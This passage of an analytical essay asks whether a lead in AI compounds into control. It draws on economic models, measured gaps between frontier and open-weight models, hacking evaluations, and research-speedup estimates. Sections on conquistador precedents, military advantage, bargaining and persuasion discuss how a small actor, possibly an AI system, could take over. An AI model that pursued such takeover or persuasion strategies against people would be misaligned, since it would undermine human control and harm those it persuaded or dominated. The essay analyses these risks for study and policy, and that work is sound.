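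If AI and people need each other, as when every AI design requires a human inspection, adding more AI raises income less and less as AI spreads. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between AI and people, 1 percent more AI adds only 0.1 percent to income. A leader could then be far ahead in deployment and gain little income from it. The feedbacks that run through income therefore depend on AI being able to do nearly everything, including the last few tasks that people would otherwise delay.

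The model leaves out war, alliances and trade in goods. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, so a bloc never loses control of its own AI.

The blocs in Sytsma's model make no decisions, except for policies that Sytsma represents by changing the values. Each bloc saves a fixed share of its income, and the follower can't choose to work harder when it falls behind. Economists who study rival firms have long made that choice central to their models.

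### How hard rivals choose to compete

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap between two competing firms tends to grow or shrink when each chooses how much effort to make. They found that competition tends to move toward the state where the firms' combined payoff is highest.

For example, suppose two equal firms earn $30 million each because they undercut each other, while a single dominant firm would earn $100 million and its rival nothing. A firm that becomes dominant gains $70 million, and its rival loses only $30 million. The firm that is slightly ahead can therefore justify spending more to become dominant than its rival can to prevent it.

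Effort is costly, though, and saving on it also raises the combined payoff. In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues found that the costs of effort and the direction of the market can reinforce each other. The follower can then work harder than the leader, even when every other effect favors the leader.

Athey and Schmutzler's *Investment and market dominance* (2001) gives a more general treatment that allows for any number of firms. It distinguishes *weak increasing dominance*, in which leading firms invest more, from *strong increasing dominance*, in which leading firms also gain market share.

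Leaders often invest more because each improvement applies to more sales. When a rival succeeds, a firm also sells less, so its investments become less valuable. Athey and Schmutzler prove that these effects lead to weak increasing dominance, where leaders invest at least as much as followers, if firms look only at immediate profits, their situations are otherwise symmetric, and investment isn't much more expensive for leaders than for followers.

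A leader that invests more does not always gain market share. Suppose one firm sells 60 million phones a year and another sells 40 million. Both cut their costs and prices, and each sells 10 million more phones. The larger firm's share drops from 60 percent to about 58 percent, so it has to improve by more than its rival to keep its share. When investment mostly takes customers from rivals, as advertising often does, the leader is more likely to gain share. A cost advantage that wears off quickly can also leave the firms with equal shares, even if the leader invests more every year.

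Athey and Schmutzler describe several situations in which followers have the advantage:

- In a race for a radical innovation, the follower may have more to gain. If the leader's product costs $8 to make, the follower's costs $10 and the new technology would cut the cost to $7, winning saves the leader $1 per unit and the follower $3.
- When customers find it hard to switch, a firm with many loyal customers loses more by cutting prices. It may therefore keep its prices high and let its rival win the new customers.
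- A leader that learns by doing may run out of things to learn before its rivals do.
- If there are more than two firms and they plan far ahead, each may invest partly to influence what the others do later, which can reverse the leader's tendency to invest more.

The limit on learning also matters for Sytsma's results. He keeps β constant, so the leader's AI improves as much from the thousandth factory that uses it as from the first. If it improved less with each new factory, both of the loops that work without an intelligence explosion would weaken as the leader grew.

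A follower's own strategy can also widen the gap. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that each choose between two lines of research, one slightly more promising. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, much as the leader in a two-boat sailing race keeps its lead by copying the moves of the boat behind it. A follower that is far behind can catch up only by doing something different, so it more often takes the less promising line, and on average it falls further behind.

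This effect is small in Cabral's model because it requires the two lines to be nearly equal. Suppose the better line succeeds 52 percent of the time and the other 48 percent. If the leader chooses the better line 60 percent of the time and the follower 40 percent, the leader gains less than one step on the follower, on average, over a hundred rounds. If one line were much better, both firms would choose it and the gap would not change.

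Athey and Schmutzler note that firms that were behind have sometimes made large investments and taken the lead, as happened in semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft. States may have even more reason to invest heavily when they are behind. A firm that falls behind often invests less because its smaller sales make each improvement less profitable. But a government that fears domination may spend more as its rival pulls away, even if the spending never makes a profit.

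## Whether AI leads have grown or shrunk so far

In Sytsma's model, whether a lead grows or shrinks depends mostly on λx, which is positive if a technological lead widens by itself and negative if copying closes it. Nobody can observe λx directly, but since 2023 several groups have measured the gaps between competing AI models. No company has pulled away from its closest rivals in that time, and models that anyone can download have mostly stayed within a year of the best ones. So λx has probably been close to zero or negative. People did nearly all the research behind these models, but AI systems are now starting to take over a substantial part of it, which could change λx.

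### How long a model stays in front

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at just over three months. It counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points, so a company could usually take the lead with a model only slightly better than the previous leader.

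A model can also lose its place to a newer one from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, so companies can stay in front for longer than their models do. But the gaps between companies were small too at the end of May 2026, as these scores from Epoch AI show for some leading models.

| Company | Model | ECI score | Time behind GPT-5.5 Pro, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
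| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 7.9 months |

GPT-5.5 Pro's score ranges from 155.8 to 167.5 within its margin of error, so even the order of the top three is uncertain. Meta set up a new AI laboratory in 2025 after a disappointing model, and less than a year later it was about four points behind the leader.

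Short leads could mean that companies copy each other quickly, as Hanson would expect. But leads would also be short without any copying if several large companies improved at the same rate, because each would pass the others whenever it released a new model. Either way, a lead of a few months has not compounded so far.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models show more clearly how quickly knowledge spreads. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Chinese companies now make most of the best ones.

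Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and the gap at about 7 points.

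The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times to allow for chance, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months, which is closer to the roughly seven months the best score takes to rise by 8 points. The margin of error for the 8-point gap is 7 to 11 points, so the change since October 2025 is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

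Over a longer period, open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called *WeirdML*, finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, which draws on other groups' data, similarly puts the lag at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing.

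Open models may be further behind than these figures suggest, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may come from hosting, because people running private benchmarks often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can make a model perform worse.

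Indices also leave out systems that companies keep to themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its own researchers had the model and its partners were already using it to find and fix software flaws, but the public could not use it yet. The models a company uses internally matter most for compounding because they speed up its research, and outsiders usually can't test them.

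### The lag in hacking skills

AISI has measured the lag separately for cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also tested models on a complete 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a model seven months older that had never led in hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

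The new range of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI had found for open models from the first nine months of 2025. But the comparison models all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match those jumps.

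Later tests included the newer closed models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new open model from Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
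| Flaws exploited to gain full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack (out of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind the leading models by AISI's earlier measure, yet those models completed more than twice as many steps as it did. CAISI separately judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

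The newest estimates put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in hacking. It also reports a lag of about seven months on an unrelated test of how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis.

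| What the test measures | Date or period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 with the stricter rule) |
| General ability (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
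| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These groups use different tests and rules, so the table doesn't show that the lag in hacking grew between July and October.

### The same lag can hide a growing gap

To turn a lag in months into a gap in ability, we need to know how fast the leader is improving. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.7. Effective computing power is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. On that estimate, an 8-point gap is equivalent to having 3.4 times as much effective computing power.

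With progress at 14 points a year, a follower four months behind has about half the leader's effective computing power. If progress became three times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the follower would have less than an eighth of the leader's. The follower would have to cut its lag to about six weeks to keep the gap in ability constant.

### What distillation and chip controls change

One way to stay close behind a leading AI developer is *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to American export controls.

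The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot may have collected few good answers to them. This fits the results but doesn't prove the accusation, since a company with fewer chips might also do worst on the newest and hardest skills. If the explanation is right, a leader can slow the copying of an ability by refusing to sell access to it, as in Kokotajlo's model of companies that hoard their discoveries.

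Estimates of training computation also suggest that followers get help from somewhere. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 to 10 each year, which would cut the computation needed by a factor of two or three over six months. Distillation could account for some of the remaining difference, as could good engineering, tuning to public benchmarks, or an error in the figure for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative.

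Chip controls are probably better at stopping a rival from overtaking the leader than at stopping it from matching the leader's previous model. To find new methods before its competitors, a company needs chips to run many experiments, and it needs still more to serve customers.

A shortage of chips may also make borrowed ideas less useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of the largest training runs by about 2.5 each year, but that of small runs by only 1.5. At those rates, over three years a developer with a huge supply of chips would become about 16 times as efficient and a small developer about 3.4 times as efficient, even if both could read the same papers. This pattern may have arisen because researchers were looking for methods that work at large scale. If it lasts, followers with few chips will gain less from published research than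 Hanson's argument implies.

### How much research improves the software

So far, copying has roughly kept up with the leaders. Whether this continues depends partly on s, the number of times software capability doubles each time total research doubles. A software explosion requires s to be above 1.

Researchers estimate s by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research. For algorithms in general, for example, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by the 7 percent yearly growth in American programming jobs to get what it considers a very rough estimate of 4. Its earlier range of 1 to 4 for AI software relies mainly on studies that measure research by the number of researchers in a field.

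Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that these measures leave out a lot. A count of papers on language misses ideas that came from image recognition, and a count of one company's staff misses ideas from universities. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at the leading companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of total research and raise s.

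They also tried a more direct measure. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold. If computation accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, so s comes out at 0.96, just below the threshold.

Their more damaging objection is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Suppose better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the chips available for experiments don't increase. If computation contributes two-thirds of research output and labor one-third, doubling the researchers raises output by only 26 percent, and the threshold for acceleration rises from 1 to 3.

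| s | Research needed for the next doubling of capability, compared with the last | Length of the next doubling if output rises in step with the number of AI researchers | The same if chips for experiments stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2.06 times as much | 3% longer | 63% longer |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times as much | 18% shorter | 30% longer |
| 3 | 1.26 times as much | 37% shorter | the same |

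Only the top of Forethought's original range would pass this test. Its later range of 0.5 to 2 already accounts for the growth in computing power behind past progress, so dividing that range by three would correct for part of that growth twice.

The dispute is mainly about how well clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Forethought expects them to do so by making experiments use less computation. Ho and Whitfill's formula allows for some substitution between labor and chips, but if experiments are indispensable, extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing and no value of s would produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate the substitution from past changes in the prices of labor and computation was inconclusive.

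OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is evidence that human researchers rely heavily on experiments, though people who have plenty of chips may use them wastefully. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, and only a few companies could run the test at full scale.

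### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company has not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work.

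Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to speed up research for AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 1 percent more research makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, which raises the ECI score by about 0.065 points. For this progress to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive.

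They then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gave no clear speedup. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers surveyed about Mythos Preview reported working about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The conclusion depends on several uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has still only been tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, and the 9 percent implied by a fourfold speedup would be enough. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by the research group METR reported gains of 1.4 to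 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of efficiency growth.

The speedup per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold speedup came during the last eight points, each of those points made the engineers about 19 percent faster, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

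We may not be able to tell from the speed of progress alone when the loop becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that this can happen before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid for other reasons, such as a growing supply of chips. The ECI's rise of 14 points a year therefore fits either a weak loop or one that has just become self-sustaining.

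Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily favor the leader. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding systems similar to those their own researchers use, so rival researchers can get much of the same speedup. The leader gains an advantage when it keeps its best system for internal use or has more chips to run it on.

### Whether money and chips are concentrating

The follower's products are much cheaper, which helps customers but leaves the follower less to reinvest. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, DeepSeek would take in about 2 percent as much as Anthropic for the same number of tasks, although its model was only about five months behind on AISI's short tasks.

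Revenue also seems to depend heavily on having the newest abilities. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. Anthropic reached that figure by selling those abilities before open models had them. Cheap open models now limit what it can charge for the same work, so it has to keep producing better models to maintain its income.

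According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. Because Anthropic started out smaller than OpenAI, its faster growth at first made the industry's revenue less concentrated. They also cite a study which found that AI chatbots are worth far more to consumers than the companies earn from them, so users keep much of the benefit.

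The evidence on chips is thin, but it fits a slow rise in concentration better than a fast one. OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew as fast as its spending, its share of the total would grow by about a tenth each year. The comparison is rough, because spending isn't the same as owning chips and the two figures cover different periods. The evidence is clearer that companies have gained relative to universities, whose share of large computing clusters has been falling, as Ho and Whitfill note.

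Investors, not customers, pay for most of what the leading AI companies spend. A follower with low revenue can therefore keep up as long as investors believe in it, and a leader can buy far more chips than its current sales would justify. If investors came to expect one company to win, they could help it win by moving their money to it.

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in computing infrastructure than in model quality, as the AI Index figures showed. If Ho and Whitfill are right that experiments limit research, the gap in computing power may predict future leads better than the gap in test scores.

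## Whether greater intelligence turns into control

A company with the best AI model gains control over others only if it can use the model to get money, weapons or authority. Test scores don't show whether it can. Its model may beat every rival at mathematics and hacking while the company still has to pay the market price for chips, obey the law and wait for building permits.

### People and other apes

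The most familiar argument that intelligence brings control compares people with other apes. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but as Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence*, their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet there are more than 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

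This comparison is weak evidence of how quickly intelligence produces control. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had little more control over the world than other large animals did. Nearly all the growth in human power came in the 12,000 years since the first farms, and human brains didn't grow during that time.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their ancestors, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another tool that makes people more powerful, as long as people keep control of it.

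Their history is right, but it doesn't show who gets the power. If one company's AI invented tools that nobody else could make or copy, the company's rivals would be in a similar position to the apes.

### Three small armies

European conquests in the early 1500s offer evidence about much smaller differences. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three commanders who defeated far larger opponents. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

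| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1519–1521 | From 1532; Spain controlled the whole region by 1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | An empire of several million people, with 80,000–300,000 warriors at the siege | An empire much larger than the Aztec one | Rich trading states, some with more cannons than he had |
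| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the siege | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Local forces in many battles |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before he arrived | No important role |

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading more history, he adds that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

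Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the explanation is strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Inca emperor had never dealt with conquistadors. When he agreed to meet Pizarro, who had promised to come in peace, Pizarro attacked his escort and took him hostage. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system with a similar edge in skill might take over large parts of the world without any miraculous technology.

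### Who did the fighting

Historians object that the Europeans were only a tiny part of the winning side. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without Cortés's native allies. The most important came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It gave Cortés tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to recover.

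Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the people who besieged the Aztec capital, according to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Ross Hassig concludes in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest* that the war was mainly a victory of some Indians over others, and that the Spaniards exploited that victory.

Afonso relied on local help too. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia*, a 1980 article, attributes European success mainly to divisions within local societies. At Goa, Afonso employed everyone from mercenaries to musicians, along with war elephants.

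The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans also expanded by deferring to states too strong to fight. In *Empires of the Weak*, he adds that they gained control of the sea largely by default, because the strongest Asian states cared mainly about land.

Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He estimates that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, and he describes conquest as convincing people to obey. A commander who wins one battle looks more likely to win the war, so more people join before the next battle.

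Events during the siege suggest that this also works in reverse. In late June 1521, the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating, according to an Oxford University Press account.

The dispute is more about who deserves the credit than about the facts. But Tlaxcala had far more soldiers than Cortés, and the Spaniards still ended up ruling Mexico. Carballo's account suggests that part of the reason is that Cortés's allies misunderstood Spain's aims. A Mexican state that won a war usually taxed the losers and let them run their own affairs, so the allies expected to stay largely independent, but Spain wanted to rule directly.

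Disease probably mattered more after the siege than during it. Smallpox arrived with Spanish troops who had come to arrest Cortés, and it killed people on both sides. Kokotajlo thinks smallpox had little to do with the capital's fall, because a huge army still defended it. But the native population of Mexico fell by perhaps 90 percent over the next century, which left Cortés's former allies much less able to resist Spain.

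Kokotajlo replies that an opponent 10,000 times as large would still be 1,000 times as large after losing 90 percent of its people. This reply assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. An army that has lost nine-tenths of its soldiers and most of its commanders may not be able to fight at all.

Successful expeditions also make better stories than failures. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the troops sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four survivors reached Mexico.

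The Spanish conquests are good evidence that an actor with almost no resources can bring down an empire that many people already want to overthrow. They are weaker evidence that a small lead in intelligence is enough to do so, because the Spaniards also brought horses, steel and new diseases.

### The military value of a lead

Kokotajlo thinks that over roughly the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology would have let a small country such as Israel defeat one as large as the United States. For readers who find 20 years too few, he suggests 40. A six-month lead would be enough by either standard if AI made progress 100 times as fast, but not if it made progress only 10 times as fast.

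He expects most of the advantage to come from better information. Modern weapons can destroy a target from far away once someone has found it, so the side that finds its enemy first has a great advantage. He also imagines swarms of drones that cost about $10,000 each, or about as much as a tank for a thousand of them. A small country would still have to manufacture these weapons in large numbers before its rivals reacted.

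In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with better technology defeated a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that technology alone doesn't explain such low losses. The Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and the coalition's advanced weapons made the consequences far worse. A more skilled army with Iraq's equipment would have done much better. The coalition was also at least as large as the Iraqi army it faced, so the war doesn't show that a small state can beat a large one.

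The American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 is a harder case for Kokotajlo. One of his readers pointed out that most of the serious weapons in the country dated from a war that had ended in 1989. American forces and their Afghan allies removed the Taliban government within about two months, but the Taliban returned to power 20 years later.

Kokotajlo answers that fighting an insurgency is a different kind of war, in which people's loyalty matters more than destroying things. This is reasonable, but it limits his claim. A technological lead may let a state defeat an army but not control the population afterward. A state with enough AI systems and robots might need less cooperation from the people it conquered, but no state has tried this.

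### The limits of prediction and speed

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence keeps producing large advantages. Chess programs are far better than people because human limitations matter a lot in chess. They argue that in many other tasks, skilled people are already close to the best possible performance, and most of the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

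Weather forecasting shows how a chaotic system limits prediction. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days, halving that error extends a useful forecast by only two days. Real forecasts are limited even more, because errors in the smallest features of the weather grow faster.

Koichi Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, applies a similar argument to rivals that try to predict each other. The computation needed to solve a problem often grows much faster than the size of the problem. If a rival has ten options at each step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation. A slight advantage in computing power therefore adds almost no foresight, and Takahashi concludes that an actor would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure nobody could outsmart it.

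Computer chess supports part of this argument but also shows what it leaves out. In the last column below, each doubling of computing power is assumed to add 60 points to a program's rating, roughly what older programs gained, and a draw counts as half a win.

| Size of the advantage | Extra days of weather forecast, from more accurate measurements | Extra steps of looking ahead, from more computing power | Average score against an otherwise equal chess program |
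|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 10-fold | 6.6 | 1 | 76% |
| 1,000-fold | 20 | 3 | 97% |

Takahashi is right that a 10 percent advantage hardly matters in any column. But a player with a thousandfold advantage wins nearly every chess game, even though that is only about ten doublings, so an actor with a large lead can still win reliably when returns diminish. Takahashi also overstates how quickly returns diminish. If the work needed to solve a problem grows with the cube of its size, a thousand times as much computing power can solve a problem ten times as large.

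Slow physical processes also limit the advantage of thinking quickly. Takahashi argues that a prediction about a rival is useful only if it extends further into the future than the rival's response time and the predictor's own communication delays. An AI system that can predict an attack an hour in advance gains little if the rival can change its plan within minutes. Developing new kinds of hardware requires physical experiments, and a simulation detailed enough to replace them may be slower than the experiments.

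Institutions add further delays. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work.

Such delays don't necessarily shrink a lead. If two countries each need two years to turn a design into weapons, the one that starts six months earlier finishes six months earlier. But its rivals have up to two years to notice the construction and respond.

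### AI models that bargain

Trade is a more ordinary way to turn intelligence into resources, and researchers have begun to test whether better AI models get better terms. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week market for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade, and then AI agents listed the goods, haggled and closed the deals by themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

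Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for research, without telling the participants. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that in two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person got Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 at random.

VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that, on average, Opus agents completed about two more deals than agents using the weaker model, sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The average deal in the real market was worth about $22, so each price advantage was more than a tenth of a typical price. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

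Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the better results probably came from the better model. The stakes were very small, though, and a company buying a factory would check the price more carefully than someone buying ping-pong balls. The advantage also lasts only until the other side gets an equally good model, which could take a while because people who don't notice a bad deal have little reason to switch models.

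Results from other experiments are mixed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents negotiated over consumer goods. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the choice of the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared AI negotiators that had good alternatives and plenty of time with others that had poor alternatives and urgent deadlines. Most of the models ignored the difference, and they even tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. A model that is good at many tasks can therefore still fail to use its owner's advantages.

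*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and measures both the total value created and how the two sides divided it. More capable models created more total value, but the company that made a model predicted who got the larger share better than the model's capability did. The division depended most on how patient the researchers told each agent to be, which accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation.

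Patience also matters in bargaining theory. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and the deal is worth less to each of them after every round without agreement. If the first side loses 5 percent of the deal's value per round and the second loses 10 percent, the first side gets 69 percent of the gains when it makes the opening offer.

Patience helps in bargaining, but it is easy to copy because anyone can tell an AI agent to be patient. An actor with large reserves, however, can hold out longer than a poor one. Existing control may therefore help more in bargaining than a small lead in intelligence.

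### AI models that persuade

Persuasion could give an actor control more directly, because the people it persuades can use their votes, money or authority on its behalf. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

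These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. The results don't fully test their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because a donor may be glad to have given money to a good cause. An official who hands over authority gives up something that is hard to get back.

An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, suggests that a lead in general intelligence isn't the main source of persuasive power. It compared 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with almost 77,000 people. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. Ten times as much general training computation added only about 1.6 percentage points to the average change in opinion. A follower that trained its model specifically to persuade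 might therefore do better than a leader that didn't.

### Taking control of institutions

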